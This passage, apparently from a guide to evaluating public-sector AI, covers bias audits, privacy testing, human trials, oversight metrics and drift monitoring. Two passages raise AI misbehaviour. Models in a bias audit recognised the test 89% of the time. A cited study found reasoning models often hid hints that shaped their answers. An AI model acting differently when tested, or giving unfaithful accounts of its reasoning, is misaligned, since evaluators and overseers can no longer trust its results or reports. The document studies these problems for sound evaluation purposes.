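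Models also recognised the tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them identical applications under different names and later asked what the request was for, the models called it a bias test 89% of the time. They ranked all such applicants equally, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby. Disguising the test by varying the applicants' qualifications brought unprompted recognition down to 2%. The researchers also tested their method by planting biases of known size. It reliably detected large ones but not the smallest, so their null result doesn't rule out small biases.

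The two audits share only one model, Qwen3.5-397B, so they don't directly contradict each other. They suggest that the benefits office should run its own test, in the format its applicants use. It could put 500 questions to the chatbot under names from different groups and count misstatements and non-answers. It should also compare two names from the same group, because the chatbot's answers may vary even when the name makes no difference. Even a perfect result wouldn't cover other signs of background, such as dialect. Swapping names in the files also wouldn't reveal that the flagging tool treats people with several jobs worse, because both versions of each file would list the same jobs.

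### The dispute over public frameworks

Including measures like these in government frameworks is politically contested in the United States. The White House defended its order to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from the NIST framework by saying that AI the government buys should reflect truth rather than "social engineering agendas". *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (Klein, 2026) reports that the administration withdrew more than 100 Education Department guidance documents in December 2026, including one on AI bias in schools.

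Critics of group measures can also argue that turning a measure into a target can lead to similar cases being treated differently. A supplier pressed to flag equal shares of files from two districts could ignore a suspicious file in one and flag an identical file in the other. Each definition of fairness also involves a value judgment that a standards agency has no obvious authority to make for everyone.

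The argument for including fairness measures is that averages can hide harm to particular groups. NIST warned in its 2023 framework that AI without proper controls can "amplify, perpetuate, or exacerbate inequitable or undesirable outcomes". An office that never compares results across groups can't find such a problem or fix it. Measuring a gap also doesn't commit anyone to a particular way of closing it.

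Paired test results give readers reason to support measuring bias, whichever group they are worried about. Gao and colleagues found bias against white applicants in newer models with the same method that found bias against Black applicants in an older one. There is a much weaker case for a framework to require equality on one particular measure, because satisfying one definition of fairness can mean violating another. Changing NIST's framework doesn't affect laws such as New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

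### What an AI system reveals about its training data

Privacy tests measure what someone could learn about a person from an AI system. Suppose the chatbot's supplier has trained it further on 10,000 old letters to applicants. The chatbot might have memorised some of them, so evaluators give it the beginning of each letter and count how often it continues with the real applicant's details, ignoring standard phrases that appear in every letter. A cleaner method is to add a few invented letters before training, each with a random eight-digit case number. If the chatbot later produces one of these numbers when given the text before it, it has almost certainly memorised the number, because a random guess has only a 1 in 100 million chance of being right.

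The result is the share of letters that evaluators recovered with particular prompts and a set number of attempts. Other prompts might recover more. A test that looks for exact wording would also miss cases where a chatbot revealed an applicant's illness in different words.

Membership inference is a subtler attack, in which the attacker tries to work out whether a person's record was in the training data. This can be harmful even if the attacker learns nothing else. If the supplier had trained the chatbot only on letters to people under investigation for fraud, knowing that a person's letter was in the data would reveal that they were under investigation. To measure the risk, evaluators run the attack on records that were in the training data and similar records that were not.

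Average accuracy is a poor summary of the result. Suppose an attack on 10,000 members and 10,000 outsiders confidently labels 100 members and 10 outsiders as members, and guesses at random for everyone else. Its accuracy would be about 50.2%, hardly better than chance. But 91% of its confident labels would be correct, and the 100 members it identified would have lost their privacy. Evaluators therefore report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate. In this example, the true positive rate is 1% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, ten times what guessing would achieve. The test needs many outsiders, because with only 1,000 of them, a single false positive would produce a rate of 0.1%.

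### Differential privacy

As with red-teaming, a low result on either test doesn't rule out a better attack or a better-informed attacker, and the supplier can't recall copies of a model that it has already shared. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, instead limits what any attacker could learn about whether a person's record was included. It does this by adding random noise during training or to published statistics. For any person and any set of possible results, the guarantee is:

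P(result with her record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without her record)

The same limit applies with the two sides swapped. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets how strict the limit is. At an epsilon of 0.1, including her record can make a result at most 1.1 times as likely. At 1, the limit is 2.7 times, and at 8 it is almost 3,000 times. Many systems use a slightly weaker version that adds a tiny probability, delta, to the right-hand side.

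The guarantee also limits membership inference. Ignoring delta, an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% can have a true positive rate of at most 0.27% if epsilon is 1. If epsilon is 8, the guarantee provides almost no protection against that attack, although the actual leak may be much smaller than the guarantee allows. A supplier that advertises differential privacy without stating epsilon therefore tells buyers very little about how well the data is protected. Buyers also need to know whether the guarantee covers a letter or a person. With an epsilon of 1 per letter, the guarantee for someone who received 20 letters could be as weak as an epsilon of 20.

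Attacks are still useful for checking the supplier's claim. If the supplier claimed that the chatbot had an epsilon of 1 and a negligible delta, the 1% true positive rate of the attack above would show an error in the claim or the software.

Differential privacy doesn't prevent a model from inferring things about people who aren't in its training data. A chatbot might learn from other people's letters that a certain combination of questions usually comes from pregnant women, and then guess that a new applicant is pregnant. On 8 December 2026 NIST (2026) published version 1.1 of its Privacy Framework, a voluntary guide separate from the AI framework. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *NIST updates privacy guidance on how AI can infer sensitive details* that the new version addresses this kind of inference. The office could test for such inference by asking red-teamers to predict a sensitive fact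 from the chatbot's outputs and checking whether they do better than they would from general statistics.

### Using sensitive data to test for fairness

The simplest way to protect data on applicants' ethnicity or health is not to collect it, but the office would then struggle to find out whether its tool treats groups differently. Leaving the data out of the tool doesn't make the tool fair either, because, as Kleinberg and colleagues note, a rule with no access to people's group membership can still be biased between groups.

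The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, is meant to allow for both fairness and privacy. Providers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The benefits office could go further by having an outside statistician hold the questionnaire answers, so that caseworkers never see them.

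Publishing the results can also reveal private information. If a table shows that the tool flagged all three applicants from a small community, their neighbours learn that each of them was flagged. The office could leave small groups out of the table, but people in those groups could not then see whether the tool works badly for them.

The office could instead add noise to the number of wrong flags. With a standard method for differential privacy, and each person counted at most once, the noise would change the count by 1/ε on average. At an ε of 0.1, the published count would be off by about 10. That would shift the false positive rate by only 0.2 points for a group of 5,000 eligible people, but by 40 points for a group of 25, making the figure useless. An ε of 1 would reduce the small group's error to about 4 points but weaken privacy. If the office combined a year's data into one figure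 covering 300 people, the error would fall to about 0.3 points at the same ε, but applicants and their advisers might have to wait a year to see it.

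## Measuring explanation, oversight and real use with people

A chatbot's error rate measures how often its answers are wrong, but whether an applicant claims the right benefit also depends on what she asks, what she leaves out and which part of the answer she believes. Similarly, an explanation shown to a caseworker is useful only if she can act on it, and human review protects applicants only if the reviewers notice mistakes. To measure these outcomes, evaluators have to recruit people and watch what they do.

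### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether language models help ordinary people decide what to do about a medical problem. The University of Oxford trial had 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK. (Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.)

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, one of them about a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search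 or their own knowledge. For each scenario, participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, on average. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as these participants, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. For example, if a third of the participants using a model named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

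The transcripts show two points at which the right answer got lost:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first loss came partly from participants giving the models incomplete information. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out important information. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

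The second loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so participants did only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

### What benchmarks and simulated users missed

Trials with people are slow, so Bean and colleagues also checked whether quicker tests would have predicted the result. They gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. The models usually beat the pass mark of about 60%, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20% in the trial.

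They then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient and asked another model for help. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations, far more often than real people did. They were also much too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either every time or never.

The simulation also didn't reliably show which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients did 30 percentage points better on one scenario than on another, real participants did only about 6 to 10 points better at choosing a course of action. For naming conditions, the simulated and real results were unrelated. An office could still use simulated applicants to find obvious faults before paying real ones to take part, but it shouldn't treat the simulated success rate as a forecast of how real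 applicants will do.

The trial has its own limits. The participants were not ill or frightened, and they used the models between August and October 2024, more than a year before the results appeared in *Nature Medicine*. Models have improved greatly since the trial. A newer one might ask about symptoms that people forget to mention, as a doctor would, and recover much of the first loss. It is less clear whether people would also choose better among its suggestions, and finding out would take another trial.

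### Designing a trial

Suppose the benefits office wants to know whether its chatbot helps people claim what they are entitled to. It needs a comparison group that uses what applicants would otherwise have, the help page and the phone line. Without a control group, the Oxford participants' 43% success rate in choosing a course of action would look like evidence that the models had misled them, but people without the models did about as well. The office should also assign people to groups at random, because if participants could choose, the more confident ones might prefer the chatbot and make it look better than it is.

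The outcome should be whether the participant fills in the claim correctly, because people can be pleased with a wrong answer. The office should name this outcome before the trial starts, so that it can't later pick whichever of twenty measures improved. Bean and colleagues published their plan in advance, although they later added the tests of the models without participants.

To make the task realistic, the office could give each participant an invented life with a part-time job, a lodger and some irrelevant details, and let them ask questions in their own words. If the instructions listed the facts in the language of the benefit rules, participants would copy them into the chatbot, and the trial would miss the kind of omission that caused trouble in Oxford. Testing with real applicants' own claims would be more realistic, but a wrong answer could cost them money. The office should start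 with invented cases and move to real ones only if the chatbot does well, and staff should check each real claim. Bean and colleagues recommend a similar progression for medical chatbots.

NIST recommends informed consent and compensation for participants in evaluations, and suggests recording whether they can withdraw consent later. Participants at the benefits office should know that the chatbot may be wrong. Staff should also correct any chatbot errors before participants leave, because someone who asked about an invented lodger in the trial may have a real lodger and rely on the wrong answer.

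NIST also asks evaluators to analyse how the people tested differ from the people who will use the system. The Oxford researchers chose groups that resembled the UK population, but everyone in them spoke English and had signed up to an online research panel. A benefits office that recruited this way would miss applicants who rarely go online, so it should also recruit in its waiting room and at advice centres.

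People who drop out can distort the comparison too. If the most confused participants stop using the chatbot, the results from those who remain will make it look better than it is. In the Oxford study, 101 people left after starting the main part. Each group lost between 20 and 30, so the researchers had no reason to suspect this problem.

The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

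n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If 50% of people claim correctly with the help page and the office hopes for 60% with the chatbot, it needs 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 384 people in each group. To detect an improvement of 5 points instead of 10, it would need about 1,560 in each. These figures assume one response per person, because two responses from the same person are not independent.

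### Costs and results that age

The Oxford researchers paid each participant £2.25, about £2,900 in total. Most of the effort probably went into other things, including the work of seven doctors, three pilot studies and a platform. A technical fault on the platform forced the team to replace 98 participants. A city office would struggle to repeat such a trial every time its supplier updated the chatbot, and an update halfway through would mean the result combined data from two versions.

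*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run such trials about the problems they meet. The solutions it documents include standard libraries of tasks and versioned test infrastructure. With a reusable set of tasks and a record of exactly which chatbot and screen design each participant saw, the office could repeat its trial on a new version of the chatbot without redesigning the trial. It would still need new participants, because the old ones would have learned the tasks.

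Trials like these also measure uplift, the amount by which AI raises what people can do:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without it

If 62% of people claim benefits correctly with the chatbot and 50% do without it, the uplift is 12 percentage points. That is good news when the task is claiming benefits, but the same result would indicate a danger if the task were breaking into a computer network. Growing interest in uplift has prompted draft guidance on measuring it, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). NIST released the draft on 24 November and is accepting comments until 22 February.

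As AI becomes more common, it gets harder to find a control group that doesn't use it. If a fifth of the control group secretly used a chatbot as good as the office's, a true uplift of 12 points would appear as 9.6. The office could forbid AI in the control group and monitor compliance to measure what the technology adds. Or it could let the control group use whatever tools they normally use, as the Oxford researchers did, and measure what its own chatbot adds to those. The second result is more useful for deciding whether to keep paying the supplier.

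### Three levels of testing in ARIA

ARIA, the NIST programme that produced the CoRIx index, combines field trials with cheaper tests. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels: model testing checks whether an application can do what its maker claims, red-teaming stress-tests it, and field testing examines how people use it in ordinary conditions. NIST expects field testing to show what content people encounter and whom it helps or harms.

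According to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), the pilot covered seven applications from five organisations. NIST chose three harmless tasks, partly as stand-ins for more serious ones. The tasks were discussing television series without revealing the plot, planning meals and planning trips. Withholding the plot, for example, is similar to protecting private information.

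Each level approached the same task differently. In model testing, the television application received a fixed set of questions about the series *Friends*. Red-teamers tried to make it reveal a spoiler or withhold harmless information, and NIST counted either as a failure. Field testers chose a series themselves and chatted until they had what they wanted, then filled in a questionnaire. Trained annotators also assessed the conversations. The pilot report gives example scores for three applications, from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk:

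| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, because they did different tasks. But an evaluator who relied on fixed questions would have underestimated the risk from the television guide and perhaps overestimated the risk from the meal planner. Part of the difference between model testing and field testing could come from the scoring, since only field testing includes users' opinions. However, the annotators' scores alone show the same pattern, rising from 2.29 in model testing to 3.58 in field testing for the television guide and falling from 6.30 to 3.56 for the meal planner.

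The overall score for each application is its worst result at any level, not an average of the three.

Field testing has its own weaknesses. The questionnaire asked people how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, not whether they cooked it. Before calibration, the experts who annotated the conversations answered "unable to determine" 111 of the 741 times they considered whether an application had broken its rules. NIST also lists an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of this kind of evaluation.

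### Whether an explanation is true

The benefits office's flagging tool might give a reason with each flag, such as "declared income does not match employers' records". Evaluators need to test separately whether the mismatch caused the flag and whether knowing about it helps the caseworker decide, because an explanation can pass either test and fail the other.

To test whether the reason is true, the office can take copies of 100 files that the tool flagged for mismatched income, change the declared income to match the records, and run the tool again. If the probability of ineligibility falls below the 30% threshold in 70 of them, the mismatch was necessary for the flag in those 70. The other 30 need a closer look, because another detail may have been enough to trigger the flag on its own, or the mismatch may have had no effect. The office should also change details that the explanation didn't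 mention. If changing the postcode moves the probability more than changing the income does, the explanation has left out a more important reason.

A language model's explanation is harder to check because it can be any text. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) tested whether models' explanations mention a known influence on their answers. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, so an honest account of its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

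Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the method still works. The office could add a harmless but irrelevant remark to some questions, find the answers that change, and check whether the chatbot's explanations mention the remark. A good result would apply only to the influences the evaluators thought to plant.

### Whether an explanation helps

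Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested the usefulness of explanations in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when the clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

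The clinicians also saw predictions from a model that was deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients over 80. These predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some of the explanations highlighted regions that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which could have warned the clinicians, so people can miss a fault even when an explanation reveals it.

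To repeat this experiment, the benefits office would show reasons to half its caseworkers and only the flags to the other half. It should use a realistic mix of right and wrong flags, because reasons may make people agree more often whether the flags are right or wrong. Suppose that caseworkers uphold 95% of right flags and overturn 60% of wrong ones without reasons, and uphold 99% and overturn 45% with them. In a test where 90% of the flags were right, accuracy would rise from 92% without reasons to 94% with them. On the office's real mix of 800 right flags and 900 wrong ones, it would fall from 76% to 70%.

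### Measuring human oversight

Human reviewers can make two kinds of mistake: upholding a wrong output and overturning a right one. Evaluators therefore measure the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct and the share of right outputs that they overturn. For caseworkers who don't see reasons, a month at the office looks like this:

| | Staff overturn the flag | Staff uphold the flag | Total |
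|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flag (applicant eligible) | 540 | 360 | 900 |
| Right flag (applicant ineligible) | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 580 | 1,120 | 1,700 |

Staff correct 60% of the wrong flags and overturn 5% of the right ones. Even though a person checks every flag, 360 applicants lose money they are entitled to.

Many organisations report only the override rate, the share of all outputs that reviewers overturn (34% here). It is easy to collect because no one has to know which flags were right. But a low override rate can mean either that the tool is good or that staff have stopped checking.

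For example, if the office used the stricter setting, the tool would raise 500 flags, of which 60 would be wrong. Careful reviewers might overturn 54 of those and 4 of the 440 right ones, an override rate of about 12%. At the current setting, overworked reviewers who overturned 12% of flags more or less at random would have the same rate, but they would correct only 108 of the 900 wrong flags and overturn 96 right ones. The software's design can also lower the rate. If upholding a flag takes one click and overturning it takes a written justification, tired staff will probably uphold more flags.

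To tell whether a tool is good or its reviewers are inattentive, senior caseworkers can audit a random sample of flags without seeing the first reviewer's decisions. The office can also add invented files with known mistakes to the queue. If reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted mistakes, their estimated catch rate is 75%, plus or minus 11 percentage points. Staff should know that the office does this from time to time. The planted files should look real and include some correct flags, because a run of obvious mistakes would make reviewers unusually alert.

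Evaluators should also compare reviewers using the tool with the tool alone and with staff working without it, because a good tool and a qualified person don't always work well together. Bean and colleagues describe a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI did alone. In another, doctors using a language model diagnosed cases only marginally better than doctors without one, and the model alone did better than either group.

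The office still has reason to keep its reviewers, since a caseworker can phone an applicant or use legal discretion that the tool lacks. But if an office cites review to justify using a tool that makes 900 wrong flags a month, it should know how many of those flags reviewers catch. NIST recommends regularly assessing whether a system's operators are competent, and a test with planted mistakes would provide some evidence of this.

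### Scoring transparency

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures what AI developers disclose about their main models. Its 100 indicators cover subjects such as training data, computing power and how people use the model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Some of the fall may be due to changes in the index, because the 2025 edition added indicators and included several companies for the first time.

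A developer that published a high error rate could earn the same credit as one that published a low rate. The index also can't show whether a disclosure is complete where outsiders can't check, or whether an ordinary person could understand it. It scores developers, so even a perfect score for the company behind the benefits chatbot wouldn't mean that the office tells applicants when AI has flagged their files.

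NIST suggests measuring whether people have access to the information they need about an AI system. An office that uses AI in its decisions could give 40 people an invented decision letter and ask them to find out whether AI played a part, which information it used and whom to contact about a mistake. Suppose 31 find out within ten minutes that AI was involved, but only 9 find the right contact. The office has disclosed that it uses AI, but most people still wouldn't know where to report a mistake.

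### Tracing past decisions

Accountability requires someone who can answer for a decision and records that let them do so. NIST recommends measuring whether developers and deployers keep clear lines of responsibility and respond to inquiries. The benefits office can test its records by trying to reconstruct a random sample of past decisions.

Suppose an auditor draws 100 decisions from the payment system rather than from the tool's own log, because some decisions may be missing from the log. For each decision, she tries to recover the version of the tool, the information it received and the person who made the decision. She finds the version in 96 cases, the inputs in 81 and the person in 90, but all three in only 74. The office should report 74%, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, rather than the 89% average of the three separate results, because knowing the version is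 little help to an applicant whose inputs are missing.

Inputs can disappear for ordinary reasons. When an applicant reports a new job, for example, the system may overwrite her old income, and the office can no longer see the figure the tool used. The auditor can check recovered records by running the same version of the tool on them and comparing the new probability with the original. This won't work as well for the chatbot, which may answer differently each time, so the office needs to store its answers along with the rules and instructions it was using that day.

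A name in a record may also be misleading, because it could belong to a shared login or to a manager who approved hundreds of decisions at once without opening the files. The auditor should contact the named person and ask whether they had the time, information and authority to decide differently. She should also record how long the whole search takes, because an applicant may have only a few weeks to appeal.

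Keeping the inputs means keeping sensitive details about people's health and income for longer. The office can limit the privacy risk by restricting who may open the records and deleting them once the period for appeals and audits ends. Deleting them earlier protects applicants' privacy but takes away their ability to show that a decision was wrong.

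## Monitoring a system after release

Tests before release show how one version of a system performed on the cases its testers had. Once people start using the system, the cases and rules change and the supplier updates the software, so the test results gradually stop applying. Sometimes they never applied to the buyer's setting.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, also supplies a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model independently after hundreds of US hospitals had installed it. The test used the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

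The researchers calculated the area under the curve, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. Epic's model got 0.63, well below what Epic had reported. Jercich writes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms.

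Epic disputed the study, and the results differed partly because the two analyses defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objects that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes alone. Billing codes are a proxy because they record what a hospital charged for, which may not match when a patient became ill.

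The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports later research comparing the model's performance across hospitals. By then more than half of US hospitals used the model, and it did worse at those with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients. The figures from 2018 and 2019 are weak evidence about the versions hospitals use today. But the later finding matters to any buyer, because a change in a hospital's patients, such as when it opens a cancer ward, can affect how well the model performs, and staff will not see the effect unless they measure again.

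### What makes monitoring hard

In March 2026 NIST published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study of the obstacles to such measurement. The study drew on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It sorted this material into six categories of monitoring. The examples in the table are from the invented benefits office.

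| Category | What it covers | What the office could track |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The chatbot's misstatement rate |
| Operational | Whether the service stays available and consistent | Hours when the chatbot is down |
| Human factors | Whether outputs are clear and useful to people | How often applicants ask the same thing twice |
| Security | Whether the system resists attacks and misuse | Attempts to open other people's files |
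| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and policies | Decision letters that fail to mention AI |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Districts where claims fall after the launch |

Workshop participants discussed human factors more, and security less, than the papers did. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. The study can't show how common or serious each problem is, because it records what people chose to mention.

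Many monitoring problems involve missing information. A model's developer often can't see how customers use it, and customers can't see what the developer has changed. Staff may also use AI through personal accounts that their employer doesn't know about. Even within one organisation, the records may be spread across several unconnected systems.

One participant said that developers have no reason to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them, and others said that companies gain little from reporting their own incidents. Many public agencies also lack the experts that monitoring requires. One participant said that approval can take months even for studies exempt from the full rules on human subjects. Participants also complained that they had no agreed standards for what to measure, and some didn't know what to do when they found an anomaly.

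### The parts of a monitor

Monitoring requires a log, a way to find out what the right output was, a baseline for comparison, an alarm and a planned response. For the flagging tool, the log should hold each application's details, the tool's version, the probability it gave, the staff decision and any later correction. The entries for each application need a shared case number. If the chatbot's supplier logs conversations under one number and the payment system records claims under another, the office can't find out whether people who read a wrong answer later lost money.

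The hardest part is usually finding out what the right output was. Staff look at flagged applications within weeks, but if the tool lets an ineligible applicant through, they may not find out until an annual review, if ever. The random audit catches some of these cases sooner. Without it, a fault that starts in January could go unnoticed until the following January.

Late outcomes can also bias early figures. Suppose senior caseworkers check whether each of the month's 1,700 flags was right, starting with the simple cases. After two weeks they have settled 1,000 flags, of which 600 were right, so precision looks like 60%. The other 700 take longer, and only 200 of them are right, so the final figure is 47%. A manager who compared this month's early figure with last month's final one would think the tool had improved. The office should measure each month's precision at the same point, such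 as six weeks after the month's last flag.

A system can also change the outcome it predicts. If a sepsis alarm leads a doctor to give antibiotics early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the alarm will look false. An applicant who hears that the office has flagged her file might correct a mistake in it before anyone decides. The log should therefore record what people did after each alert as well as how the case ended.

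### Three causes of drift

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, its behaviour or the world it describes. At the benefits office, the inputs change when rising rents lead more applicants to ask about lodgers. The chatbot may be as accurate on each topic as before, but it now gets more questions on a topic where it makes more mistakes.

The relation between inputs and outcomes can change while the inputs stay the same. If the city raises the income limit on 1 April, the correct answer to "Can I earn £900 a month?" changes that day. The flagging tool would have the same problem if employers started reporting wages weekly. Mismatches between declared and recorded income would become common among eligible people, so a mismatch would be a much weaker reason to flag someone.

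The supplier can also replace the model, rewrite its hidden instructions or adjust a filter without telling the office. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that they struggled to keep up with suppliers' rapid releases and to check new features before people used them. The office can look for unannounced changes by asking the chatbot the same 100 questions every week and comparing its answers with last week's. Some answers will differ even when the supplier has changed nothing, but if 4 normally change in substance and one week 30 do, the supplier has probably changed something.

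Each cause needs a different remedy. The office can move staff onto a topic that has become popular, update the rulebook that the chatbot consults, or ask the supplier to restore the old version. A contract that requires the supplier to give notice of changes would help, but the office could still use the fixed questions to check whether the supplier kept to it.

### The population stability index

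Outcomes arrive late, so many organisations watch the inputs in the meantime. A common measure is the population stability index, which compares each category's share of cases with its share in a baseline period:

index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose 50% of questions to the chatbot used to be about deadlines, 30% about documents and 20% about income rules, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. Deadlines contribute −0.10 × ln(0.8), or 0.022, documents contribute nothing, and income rules contribute 0.10 × ln(1.5), or 0.041. These add up to an index of 0.063. A common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.1 as stable.

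The error rate may still have changed. Suppose the chatbot misstates the rules in 2% of answers about deadlines and documents but in 12% of answers about income. The new mix of questions then raises its overall error rate from 4% to 5%. If the shares had instead moved to 60%, 30% and 10%, the index would have been higher, at 0.088, but the error rate would have fallen to 3%. If the income limit changed overnight while people asked the same questions, the index would be zero however many answers became wrong.

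The index can also rise by chance. With three categories and only 100 questions in each period, it would average about 0.04 even if nothing had changed. The index can help caseworkers decide where to look first, but they still have to grade some answers to learn whether the chatbot is making more mistakes.

### Control charts

The office's random audit put the chatbot's misstatement rate at about 4%, twice the limit, so staff now answer the questions about income. Suppose the chatbot still drafts answers to those questions for testing, though applicants never see the drafts. Each week caseworkers audit 400 of its answers and drafts, drawn at random. A control chart plots the weekly error rate and raises an alarm when the rate goes further above the baseline than luck would normally take it. By convention, the upper limit is three standard errors above the baseline:

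upper limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 0.04 + 3 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 400) = 0.069

The alarm sounds when the misstatement rate exceeds 6.9%, which means 28 or more misstatements in 400 answers. If the true rate stays at 4%, false alarms occur less than once in five years.

The chart rarely gives false alarms, but it is slow to detect a real problem. If the true rate rises to 6%, caseworkers will find an average of 24 misstatements a week, which is below the limit. They will find 28 or more in only about one week in four. There is a 36% chance that the chart gives no alarm for a whole month while the chatbot makes 50% more misstatements than before.

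An unusually low rate of misstatements also deserves attention. If caseworkers find only 3 one week, the chatbot may have improved, or a new grader may have missed some.

### Adding up small changes

A control chart judges each week separately, so it ignores a run of weeks that are all slightly bad. A cumulative-sum chart adds them up. The office chooses a reference value halfway between the 16 misstatements it expects at a 4% rate and the 24 it would expect at 6%. Each week it adds the number of misstatements above 20 to a running total, or subtracts the shortfall, but never lets the total fall below zero:

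new total = max(0, old total + misstatements − 20)

Suppose the alarm sounds when the total reaches 10. If caseworkers find 23, 25 and 22 misstatements in three successive weeks, the total rises to 3, then 8, then 10. The alarm sounds in the third week, although none of the three weekly counts would have triggered the control chart.

The table gives approximate averages for two versions of each chart. The stricter control chart has its limit at two standard errors instead of three.

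| Alarm rule | Time between false alarms | Wait if the rate rises to 5% | Wait if it rises to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control chart, 28 misstatements | 5.7 years | 21 weeks | 4.4 weeks |
| Control chart, 24 misstatements | 30 weeks | 4.8 weeks | 1.9 weeks |
| Cumulative sum, total of 10 | 7 years | 12 weeks | 3.2 weeks |
| Cumulative sum, total of 6 | 14 months | 6.5 weeks | 2.2 weeks |

With an alarm at 10, the cumulative sum outperforms the usual control chart on every measure, and its advantage is largest for the small rise to 5%. Lowering the alarm to 6 warns the office another few weeks sooner, but false alarms on each chart then come every 14 months instead of every seven years. An office with 20 such charts, for different topics and groups of applicants, would get a false alarm about every three weeks, and staff might start ignoring all alarms.

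A cumulative sum is also sensitive to a wrong baseline. If the chatbot's error rate had always been 5% and the office had underestimated it, an alarm set at 10 would sound about every 12 weeks even though nothing had changed. Such an underestimate is quite possible, because the office's original audit had a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. Ten weeks of audits, or 4,000 answers, would reduce the margin to about 0.6 points. Rao and colleagues list the choice of baselines and thresholds among the gaps in current practice.

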